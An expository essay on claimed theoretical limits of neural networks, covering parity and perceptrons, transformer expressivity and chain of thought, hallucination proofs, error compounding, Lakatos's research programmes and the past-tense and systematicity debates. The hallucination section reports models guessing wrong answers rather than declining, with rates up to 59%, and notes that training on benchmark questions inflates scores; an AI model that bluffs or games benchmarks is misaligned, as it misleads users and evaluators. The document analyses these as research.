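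Minsky and Papert also proved that for images of unlimited size, no fixed d is enough to decide whether a figure is in one piece. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) contrasted this task with telling triangles from squares, which a small perceptron can do easily. These results concern how much of the image each detector must see, since a single detector that saw all of it could do either task. But using such a detector would defeat the purpose of building a network from simple parts.

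The book had no comparable theorem about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement" that extending their work to such networks would be sterile. They invited others to confirm or reject this judgement, which turned out to be wrong. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer network for parity that David Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. For n bits, the first layer has n neurons, and neuron i outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are 1. The output neuron adds the odd-numbered results and subtracts the even-numbered ones. The string 1011 has three 1s, so the first three neurons output 1 and the fourth outputs 0. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that a network could learn parity from random starting weights.

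By then the book had a reputation for proving much more than it did. Papert wrote that people took it as proof that neural networks were finished, although more than half of it described things perceptrons can do. He accepted some of the blame, because the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. He also admitted to "some hostility", since he and Minsky thought neural networks were a waste of research money.

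Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that evidence alone never closes a scientific controversy, and that one side wins by gathering allies and resources. That helps to explain how people came to treat a theorem about one class of networks as a verdict on a larger class. The theorem's truth did not depend on which side won. A reader in 1969 could have checked which class it covered and seen that it did not rule out multilayer networks.

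An open question did not justify confidence either. In 1988 Papert complained that the celebrated new networks had solved only toy problems. One had needed 2,232 training steps to learn the two-input task above, and no theory showed that such methods would work at a realistic size. His objection was fair at the time. The success of networks with billions of weights has since resolved it in practice, though without the theory he wanted.

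### Parity and the transformer

Parity has also served as a test case for the transformer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) begins with hard attention, in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the input bits so that they draw the attention heads to them. However long the input, the output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits. Flipping any of the remaining bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network must get some inputs wrong. A similar argument shows that the network can't always tell whether brackets match.

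Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn could not prove an equally strong limit for them, and explained that doing so would solve a major open problem in the theory of computation. He did prove that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As inputs get longer, the network's confidence in its answer about parity must therefore fall towards that of a guess.

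A transformer can always be right while having little confidence in its answers. Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity at every length, and it made no mistakes in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits. By their formula, it gives the correct answer for a 99-bit string a probability of at most about 0.50005, which is still above one half. They also showed that an idealised form of layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals in a network, can raise this probability arbitrarily close to 1. Hahn's proof assumes that small changes in a signal have only small effects, so it doesn't apply to that form. However, the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained did not learn parity.

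*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), covers a further case, in which the precision of the arithmetic stays fixed as the input grows. The verdict on parity depends on which of these networks a critic means by "transformer":

| Transformer | Can some setting of the weights compute parity at every length? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention | No |
| Soft attention, fixed precision | No |
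| Soft attention, precision that grows with the input | Yes |
| Soft attention and growing precision, writing one step per bit | Yes |

The negative results don't give an input length at which a particular product will fail. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no errors on inputs up to that length, though it may need more layers, more attention heads or larger weights. He therefore did not regard his theorems as conclusive evidence about the limits of real systems.

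### The limits of answering at once

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved more broadly that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class is defined using threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

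In the proof, precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, so a million-token input allows some small multiple of 20 bits. This is a reasonable model of real networks, which mostly use 16 or 32 bits. The limit arises because a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. If so, the transformer's rivals gain an advantage only if they give up some of the speed that parallelism provides.

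A critic must also show that a task lies outside TC⁰ before concluding that these transformers cannot do it, and this often requires an unproved assumption. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly.

| Task, for inputs of every length | Assumption needed to put it out of reach |
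|---|---|
| Deciding whether a set of if-then rules is consistent | TC⁰ is smaller than P |
| Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC⁰ is smaller than NP |
| Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution | None |

The result for planning needs no assumption. Tom Bylander showed in 1991 that planning in general is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ does not contain those problems. Most researchers believe that no fast program of any kind can solve every planning problem. If they are right, conventional planners have the same limitation, so the result gives little support to the claim that "language models can't plan". The result is also consistent with GPT-5 solving more than half of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, because a system can solve many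 problems without being able to solve all of them.

Merrill and Sabharwal state two more limits on their theorem. The theorem concerns exact solutions to sufficiently large problems, so a transformer could still solve small cases. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output while working towards an answer, as today's reasoning models do.

### What written steps add

Parity shows why writing down intermediate results helps. A model reading 1011 can write the parity so far after each bit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new digit depends only on the digit written before it and the next bit of the string, so no step is hard, however long the string is.

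Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much such steps add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. For an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Little more, and only problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute in one pass, including parity |
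| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a later proof that a transformer with ordinary soft attention and unlimited steps can carry out any computation.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system which spends the same time on every word can't be reasoning properly. These theorems support that argument for models that answer immediately, if TC⁰ is smaller than P, but contradict it for models that are allowed to write as much as they need, including the leading models of 2026.

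A computation that is possible in principle may still take too many steps to run. If a method needs n² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a million tokens of working. Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer for so many steps would often be impractical. Their proofs also do not show that training would find the right weights.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

Researchers had believed some assumptions of this kind for decades, and several turned out to be false in October 2026. The 3SUM hypothesis held that no method can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis made a similar claim, with n³ steps, about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted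 both with algorithms that an Anthropic model had found, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Later that month, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic*, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to satisfy logical formulas.

None of the transformer results above depends on these hypotheses, but one well-known argument about rival designs has lost some support. In 2024, Josh Alman and Hantao Yu argued that architectures much faster than the transformer on long inputs can't reliably find the two most similar documents in a large collection. They relied on a conjecture that follows from a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false too. The conjecture could still be true, but one of the main reasons for believing it no longer holds.

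The assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P is much safer. The October results lowered particular exponents by tiny amounts, whereas if TC⁰ equaled P, circuits with a fixed number of layers could solve every problem that a fast algorithm can. But nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026, and Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) confirms that the P versus NP problem was still open in December.

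A proof from November doesn't settle these questions either. Anthropic and OpenAI showed that no reasonably small circuit made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number derived from a square grid of numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal had listed the permanent among the tasks that transformers can't do if they answer at once. But as Fortnow's blog explains, the new proof doesn't carry over to ordinary logic circuits, which may be more powerful. Two earlier results together show that these transformers can't compute the permanent. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a stricter version of TC⁰ does not contain it, and David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that this version can compute anything such a transformer can, even one with far more precise arithmetic than real computers use.

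One limit on written steps has become less secure. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with steps in proportion to n can't recognise every context-free language, a large family that includes the grammars of most programming languages, unless a program can do so in roughly n² time. The fastest known method takes about as long as multiplying two grids of numbers. The exponent for that multiplication fell from about 2.37 to 2.25 in October 2026, so the limit still holds by present knowledge, but the exponent is now closer to 2.

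### Must every language model hallucinate?

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model generates. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid them completely. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the answer of a "ground truth" function that some program can compute.

Proofs of this kind use a method called diagonalisation. Take any list of models that a program can generate, and number the possible questions. Define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 then gets question 5 and every later question wrong, and every other model on the list likewise fails from its own number onward.

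The result applies to a very large class of systems. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it holds whatever the architecture, training data or prompt. The argument assumes only that language models are programs, so it applies equally to a system of hand-written rules and gives no reason to prefer such a system. The taxonomy concludes that models need outside help, such as a search tool. But a model with a search tool is still a program, so the theorem still applies unless the tool brings in correct answers from outside.

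The task is equally unusual, because the truth function is constructed to make the models wrong, whereas real facts about medicine or history don't depend on what a model will answer. The standard of success is also extreme, because a single error counts as failure, and so does "I don't know" whenever the truth function gives an answer.

A model could also be wrong on infinitely many questions that nobody ever asks, such as those more than a billion words long. Suzuki, He and colleagues make this kind of reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, provided the data represent the questions people will ask. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that errors can't be avoided when the world keeps producing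 new kinds of question. This worry is more realistic than the diagonal argument, but it applies to every system that learns from examples.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that is more useful in practice. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the data. A calibrated model has to give some probability to the missing facts, but it can't distinguish them from plausible falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once,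 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound covers models that always produce a statement and stay calibrated, and later training can change both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and replies "I don't know" to anything else is very limited, but it never hallucinates, which is enough to refute the claim.

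Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the way developers train and grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing but can't lose one. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, a model with a 50% chance of being right would lose one point on average by guessing (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1). It should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

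If hallucination were mainly a fixed property of language models, leading models should guess at similar rates. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Its reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these rates:

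| Model | Guessed when it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A limit that applies to all language models can't explain a difference between 4% and 59%. The cause must be something that varies between the models, and training is an obvious candidate. The lowest rate is still above zero, so these figures don't contradict Xu and colleagues.

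These rates also aren't the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions, while one that answers 50% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on 5.5%. A model can get a perfect rate by refusing everything. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini declined none of 100 questions that it was supposed to decline, but declined all of them when given a simple instruction. A program that declined every question would have done equally well, so a fair test also needs questions that the model should answer.

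### Do small errors doom long answers?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has argued in lectures since 2023 that models which write one token at a time can't be made reliable without a major redesign. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

> (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 0.00004. The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Writing one token at a time doesn't imply any of these assumptions. Raju and Netrapalli found that errors within an answer tend to be related, and a reasoning model can correct a mistake before giving its final answer.

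Suppose the model repairs a share r of its errors. The probability of success becomes:

> (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If the model repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors is 0.0001 and success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 0.90. The same model can look hopeless or fairly reliable depending on its repair rate, which LeCun's formula leaves out. Engineers can measure and improve that rate, so the argument does not prove that every system in the class must fail.

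Repair only delays the decline. At 100,000 tokens, the same model's chance of success is back to about 0.00005. To keep that chance constant as answers get longer, the rate of unrepaired errors has to fall in inverse proportion to their length. So LeCun is right that a fixed rate of unrepaired errors eventually ruins any answer that is long enough, but the same is true of a person copying a long number by hand.

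The computation required to lower the error rate can grow slowly. In the voting method of Meyerson and colleagues, an answer must lead by a set number of votes. When each vote is right 99% of the time, raising that number by one cuts the error rate about 99-fold, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. This works only where a harness can divide the task into short steps and most votes on each step are right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, extra votes will not correct it.

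## When do repeated failures justify giving up on a design?

Unless a proof rules out a design, its supporters can answer each failure with a repair. They add training data, change the architecture or build a better harness, and the next system passes the test that the last one failed. Critics then find another failure. After several rounds, supporters cite the problems they have solved, and critics cite the new ones. Counting failures doesn't settle the argument, because people find more faults in a design when they test it more.

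The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed around 1970 that we should look at the repairs rather than the failures. A repair counts in favour of a design if it leads to correct predictions about something else, but counts for little if it only removes the failure that prompted it.

### Repairs that predict something new

Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought Popper's account of refutation made too much good science look irrational. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun implies that nearby stars shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Copernicus published the theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Astronomers had kept the theory anyway, and they were right to, because the shift was real but too small for earlier telescopes to detect.

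Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with the same central assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes their parts:

- Hard core: the assumptions that supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation.
- Protective belt: the auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails, such as the number of planets.
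- Positive heuristic: the programme's own suggestions for changing the belt, such as looking for an unseen planet when an orbit is wrong.

Because of Duhem's problem, supporters can always protect the core by blaming the belt of auxiliary assumptions. Lakatos allowed this, but he distinguished good changes to the belt from bad ones. The first theory is C + A₁, where C is the core and A₁ is the original set of auxiliary assumptions. The repaired theory is C + A₂, which keeps the core and replaces A₁ with a new set, A₂.

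The repair is theoretically progressive if C + A₂ predicts a new fact that C + A₁ did not, and empirically progressive if at least one such prediction turns out true.

A programme is progressive if its repairs meet both conditions, and degenerating if they don't. Proposing an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus met both, because astronomers used the proposal to predict where Neptune would be and found it. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists explained why, but Lakatos thought they devised all such explanations after the event and never successfully predicted anything surprising.

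At first, Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it yet and no rival theory predicted it. By that standard, Einstein's theory would have earned no credit for explaining Mercury's odd orbit, because astronomers had known about the orbit for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as new if the programme's core was not devised to explain it.

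Zahar's amendment suits AI, where the benchmarks are usually public before engineers make a repair. A repair should count in a design's favor only if engineers didn't design it for the benchmark it improves. Canon layers meet this standard because Allen-Zhu developed them on artificial tasks, and they then helped on ordinary benchmarks. If a team instead adds a benchmark's own questions to the training data, the next model will probably pass whether or not the design is good at the skill being tested.

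Suppose a design has an even chance of suiting a task. A repair fitted to the old test will pass it whether or not the design suits the task, so the pass leaves the probability at 0.5. Now suppose the team predicts success on a different test, which a suitable design would pass 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 10% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 0.89, and a failure lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 0.18.

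### Theories of the whole mind

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used Lakatos's ideas to defend cognitive architectures against critics who thought nobody could refute them. A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed mechanisms behind all human thought, written as a computer program. Two well-known examples are Soar, Newell's own candidate, and ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson. To model a task such as mental arithmetic, researchers add knowledge about the task to the program. If the model then behaves unlike a person, they can blame the knowledge they added and keep the architecture.

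Newell replied that people should judge such theories as research programmes, by how they grow. But not every research programme is progressive, so Cooper (2006), in *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes*, examined the histories of Soar and ACT-R. Both had developed broadly as Lakatos described, but both had also changed in ways he would have called pseudo-scientific, Soar more often than ACT-R. Cooper concluded that Newell's defence of Soar did not hold up in practice. An earlier critique, *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), had found that Newell's arguments did not adequately answer the problems that psychology's grand theories had faced in the 1930s.

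Neither result means that psychologists should give up on cognitive architectures. *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (Cooper, 2007) argues that such a theory can still develop scientifically if its developers follow broadly Lakatosian principles, even though no single experiment can refute it. But the developers have to show that it is developing this way by going through the record of changes one version at a time.

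### Neural networks as a language for hypotheses

Doerig and colleagues make a similar defence of neural networks as models of the brain. They call their programme neuroconnectionism. Its core is the claim that researchers can best understand the brain's computations by modelling them in networks defined by an architecture, training data, an objective and a learning rule. The belt consists of particular hypotheses, for example that a convolutional network is a good model of human vision. If an experiment refutes one of these hypotheses, researchers should replace it and keep the core.

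*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to critics of neural networks as models of vision, expresses the same idea in its title. A false sentence does not refute the language it is written in, and on this view a network that fails refutes only the hypothesis it expresses. Ten of the 15 people who wrote the reply had also co-written the earlier paper, so the two are not independent endorsements of the idea.

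The comparison is fair, but it applies to successes as well. If neural networks are a language, one network that matches the brain supports the hypothesis it expresses and not neural networks in general, just as a true sentence doesn't confirm English. Supporters can still claim that the language is useful because it keeps leading them to discoveries.

The history of vision models gives some support to that claim. The table follows the account by Doerig and colleagues, with a judgement on each repair by Lakatos's rule:

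| Problem | Repair | Did it lead to anything new? |
|---|---|---|
| An early model called HMAX resembled some brain cells but could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs | Convolutional networks trained on large collections of photographs | Yes. Although trained only to label pictures, they matched activity in successive visual areas of the brain |
| Signals in these networks flowed only forwards, so they could not reproduce how brain activity changes over time | Recurrent connections, which feed signals back | Partly. They fitted the later brain activity, as intended, and also matched behaviour better |
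| The networks needed millions of labelled examples, which people do not | Training without labels | Yes. They matched the brain at least as well, and a version trained on blurrier images fitted the visual cortex of mice better |

Predictions made before the experiment are even better evidence. Researchers have used networks to design images that should strongly activate chosen neurons in a living brain, and the neurons fired more than they did for natural images. Bao and colleagues used a network to identify a few dimensions along which objects differ. These dimensions also described the responses of cells in a part of the monkey's visual cortex where nobody had found a clear pattern before.

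Other evidence is less favourable. Around 2014, the networks that were best at recognising objects also predicted brain activity best. That relationship no longer holds, and Doerig and colleagues report that agreement with the brain has fallen steadily when researchers take the order of the visual areas into account. They respond that neuroscientists need to build their own networks instead of using ones designed for engineering. This is a reasonable response, but by their own standard it should count in the programme's favour only when the new networks predict something that the engineering networks did not.

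### Without a deadline, when should anyone stop?

A serious weakness of Lakatos's rule is that it sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, and Copernicus's supporters would have missed any deadline shorter than 295 years.

The verdict that a programme is degenerating can also look foolish in hindsight. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, applied the method to research on IQ scores. He judged that explaining the differences between groups by their environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported huge gains in scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

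Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's method faces a dilemma. If it requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it doesn't, it is hard to distinguish from having no rules. Lakatos answered that his method was meant to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists, so people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they honestly admitted its record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the dilemma as unsolved.

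Engineers need advice as well as appraisal, and they can get a deadline from something that Lakatos left out, the cost of carrying on. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that its design can do a task. If it can, each serious repair has a 30% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. After n failed repairs, the probability that the design can do the task is:

> 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

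The chance that the next repair works is 30% of that:

| Failed repairs | Chance that the design can do the task | Chance that the next repair works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.8% |

If success is worth 20 times the cost of one repair, another attempt is worth making only while its chance of success is above 5%, so the team should stop after five failures. If success is worth 200 times the cost, the team should stop after twelve. Two teams with the same record of failures can therefore reasonably make different decisions. A team that stops after five should not announce that the design is hopeless, because there is still about a one in seven chance that the design would have worked.

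Lakatos's distinction affects the 30%. A team that has found the cause of a failure, and confirmed other predictions from that diagnosis, can expect more from its next repair than a team changing settings at random. The alternatives matter too. If a rival design offers a 10% chance of success for the same money, the team should switch to it after two or three failures, even though its own design would still be worth pursuing if there were no rival.

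### Can a very flexible design forbid anything?

A programme's core can also be compatible with every result, so that no failure counts against it. Schultheis raises this problem for ACT-R in *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*. Suppose people respond more slowly in condition A than in condition B. If researchers could just as easily have built an ACT-R model that is slower in condition B, then the model they did build explains little about why people behave as they do.

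ACT-R gives modelers a lot of freedom. Its core has stayed the same since 1976, but the version Schultheis examined had about 50 adjustable parameters, and its developers recommended values for only a few. Schultheis also used ACT-R to imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. ACT-R models can therefore compute any computable function.

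This second result is less damaging than it sounds. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow the steps of a Turing machine, and Newell had argued that any system with human-level intelligence must be able to do this. Two systems that compute the same function can still differ in how long they take and what mistakes they make, and psychologists test theories of the mind on these differences. The adjustable parameters are a bigger worry, because researchers can adjust them to fit the times and mistakes as well.

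The class of all neural networks has a similar problem because it rules out almost nothing. Mathematicians have proved that for any function of a very broad kind, some network approximates it as closely as anyone likes. Marcus (1998) points out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that these proofs don't show that a network of a given size can represent the function, or that any network would learn it. A particular architecture with a particular training recipe therefore rules out much more than the class as a whole. Kieval (2026) goes further in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, arguing that generic networks with few theoretical constraints don't qualify as scientific representations of what they model.

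Supporters can answer this objection by stating the narrowest class they are willing to defend and a result that would count against it. Two long disputes about language show what happens when supporters do this and when they don't.

### The past tense of English verbs

Young children who have correctly said "went" often start saying "goed". The traditional explanation is that they have learned the rule of adding "-ed" and are applying it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered an alternative in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They trained a small neural network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network contained no explicit rule or separate list of exceptions, yet it also went through a stage of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs.

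Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988, *On Language and Connectionism*. Among their objections were these:

- The network made the childlike mistakes because Rumelhart and McClelland had started with a few common verbs, many of them irregular, and then suddenly added hundreds more, most of them regular.
- It represented a word as a collection of overlapping groups of three sounds, which cannot distinguish every pair of words.
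- It saw only sounds, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.
- It did badly on many verbs that it had not seen.

Later tests supported the last objection. Marcus describes experiments in which Sandeep Prasada and Pinker gave the network invented verbs. It produced "fraced" as the past tense of "slace", "imin" for "smeeb" and "freezled" for "frilg". English speakers, by contrast, can add "-ed" even to words with unfamiliar sounds, as in "out-Gorbacheved".

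These are good reasons to reject that network as a model of children. Pinker and Prince also concluded more broadly that networks of this kind lack the variables people have, which can stand for any verb. The 1986 network's mistakes alone could not establish this, because the way it represented sounds may have caused them.

Thirty years later, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tested a much better network, an encoder-decoder, in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). An encoder-decoder reads a word one sound at a time and then writes the answer the same way, which removed the problem with groups of three sounds. The network learned the verbs in its training data almost perfectly and inflected nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. During training, it switched back and forth between right and wrong forms of some irregular verbs, although nobody had suddenly changed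 its vocabulary.

This repair, reading sounds in order, answered one of the objections but predicted nothing more by itself. But engineers had developed encoder-decoders for other jobs, such as translation, so the networks' success with verbs counts as new under Zahar's amendment. That success is good evidence that networks can learn English past tenses without a built-in rule. It doesn't show whether children learn them in the same way, because a system can produce the right answers by a method that no child uses.

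Kirov and Cotterell did make a prediction that bears on the second question. People disagree about the past tense of invented verbs and prefer some forms to others. If the network learned as people do, it should have similar preferences. Kirov and Cotterell compared its outputs with earlier data from human volunteers and reported a reasonable match.

That match did not last. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network repeatedly with different seeds and found that its agreement with people varied considerably between runs. Because people also vary, they then treated each trained network as one volunteer and combined the results. The combined networks agreed with the human data less well than an older rule-based model did. Different training methods and ways of measuring agreement led to the same conclusion.

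The improvement in the network's accuracy has therefore held up, but the bolder prediction about human preferences has not. Corkery and colleagues cautiously concluded that there was too little evidence to call neural networks a good model of how people do this task, and accepted that other architectures might do better.

### Two questions about systematicity

The second dispute began with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks do not explain it.

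A system that works with symbols represents "John saw Mary" by combining separate symbols for John, Mary and seeing, so it already has everything it needs to represent "Mary saw John". A network may represent the two sentences without any part that stands for Mary in both, so it could learn one sentence and not the other.

People often run together two questions about this argument:

- Can a neural network behave systematically?
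- Do neural networks explain why human minds are always systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking the second question. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, for example by carrying out the operations of a symbol system, as a computer's circuits carry out a program. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). Because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, systematic behaviour alone cannot answer their challenge.

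*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, such as "is tall", which together make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. Both understand the whole language, but only the first speaker's knowledge explains why no sentence is missing from what that speaker understands.

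Behaviour can still provide evidence about which kind of speaker we have. We can teach both speakers one sentence with a new name, "Zoe is tall", and ask what "Zoe is angry" means. The first speaker should know, and the second has no way to work it out. Most later experiments on neural networks have followed this pattern.

The symbolic explanation needs an auxiliary assumption too. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that someone could design an unsystematic symbol system, in which only John can be the one who sees. They reply that such a restriction would make the system more complicated and need a special reason, so symbol systems are systematic by default. This gives symbol systems an advantage over networks, but a smaller one than if symbols made unsystematic minds impossible.

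### Why early networks could not copy a digit

Marcus turned the complaint about networks into a precise claim about learning. In one experiment, he trained a network to copy strings of ten binary digits, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see a short version of this pattern expect the answer for 11111 to be 11111. Given an odd number, the network copied the first nine digits but gave 0 for the last. Changing the number of layers or hidden units, the learning rate, or the order of the examples made no difference.

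The training procedure explains why. It adjusts the weight on each connection by:

> change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the unit that sends the signal

The last input was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The weights leading to each output also change independently of those leading to the other outputs, so learning to copy nine digits does not help the network copy the tenth. Marcus called the region covered by the training examples' feature values the "training space", and argued that networks of this type cannot extend a rule like copying beyond it. Some setting of the weights would copy all ten digits, so his argument, unlike the theorems in *Perceptrons*, is about what the network can learn.

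He limited the claim to feedforward networks, simple recurrent networks and any other model that trains each weight independently, so it excludes networks that share weights between positions, as convolutional networks do. Suppose every output is w times the input in the same position, with one w for all ten positions. Training on the first nine digits sets w to 1, and the network then copies the tenth digit correctly even though no training example had a 1 there.

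This is the most useful kind of criticism for deciding whether to give up on a design, because it explains which networks will fail, on what, and why more examples of the same kind won't help. Supporters can also learn from it what to change. But if they repair the design by sharing weights, they build in the assumption that the same rule holds at every position, and a critic can fairly say that the designer, not the training, supplied this part of the solution.

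### Basic settings and practice at learning

*Generalization without Systematicity*, a 2018 paper by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, revived the dispute with a test called SCAN. A network had to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Recurrent networks got over 99% right when the test commands were a random sample. In a harder version, the networks saw other verbs in many combinations during training, but saw "jump" only by itself. Even the best network then translated only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" correctly.

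Many researchers built similar tests, and standard transformers failed those too. Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) that basic settings caused much of the failure. They changed how the network scaled its inputs and encoded the positions of words, reused the same layer several times, and dropped the usual rule for when to end training. Accuracy rose from 35% to 81% on COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical form, and from 50% to 85% on a test with instructions longer than those in training.

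On ordinary test data, the old and new settings usually gave the same scores. Researchers who chose their settings by those scores could not tell that they were choosing badly, so the earlier failures were weak evidence against transformers in general. A few simple changes helped on five different datasets, so the repair also did more than answer a single objection. But it still left almost a fifth of the COGS answers wrong. And because the repair makes systematic behaviour depend on getting the settings right, it does not explain why human minds are always systematic.

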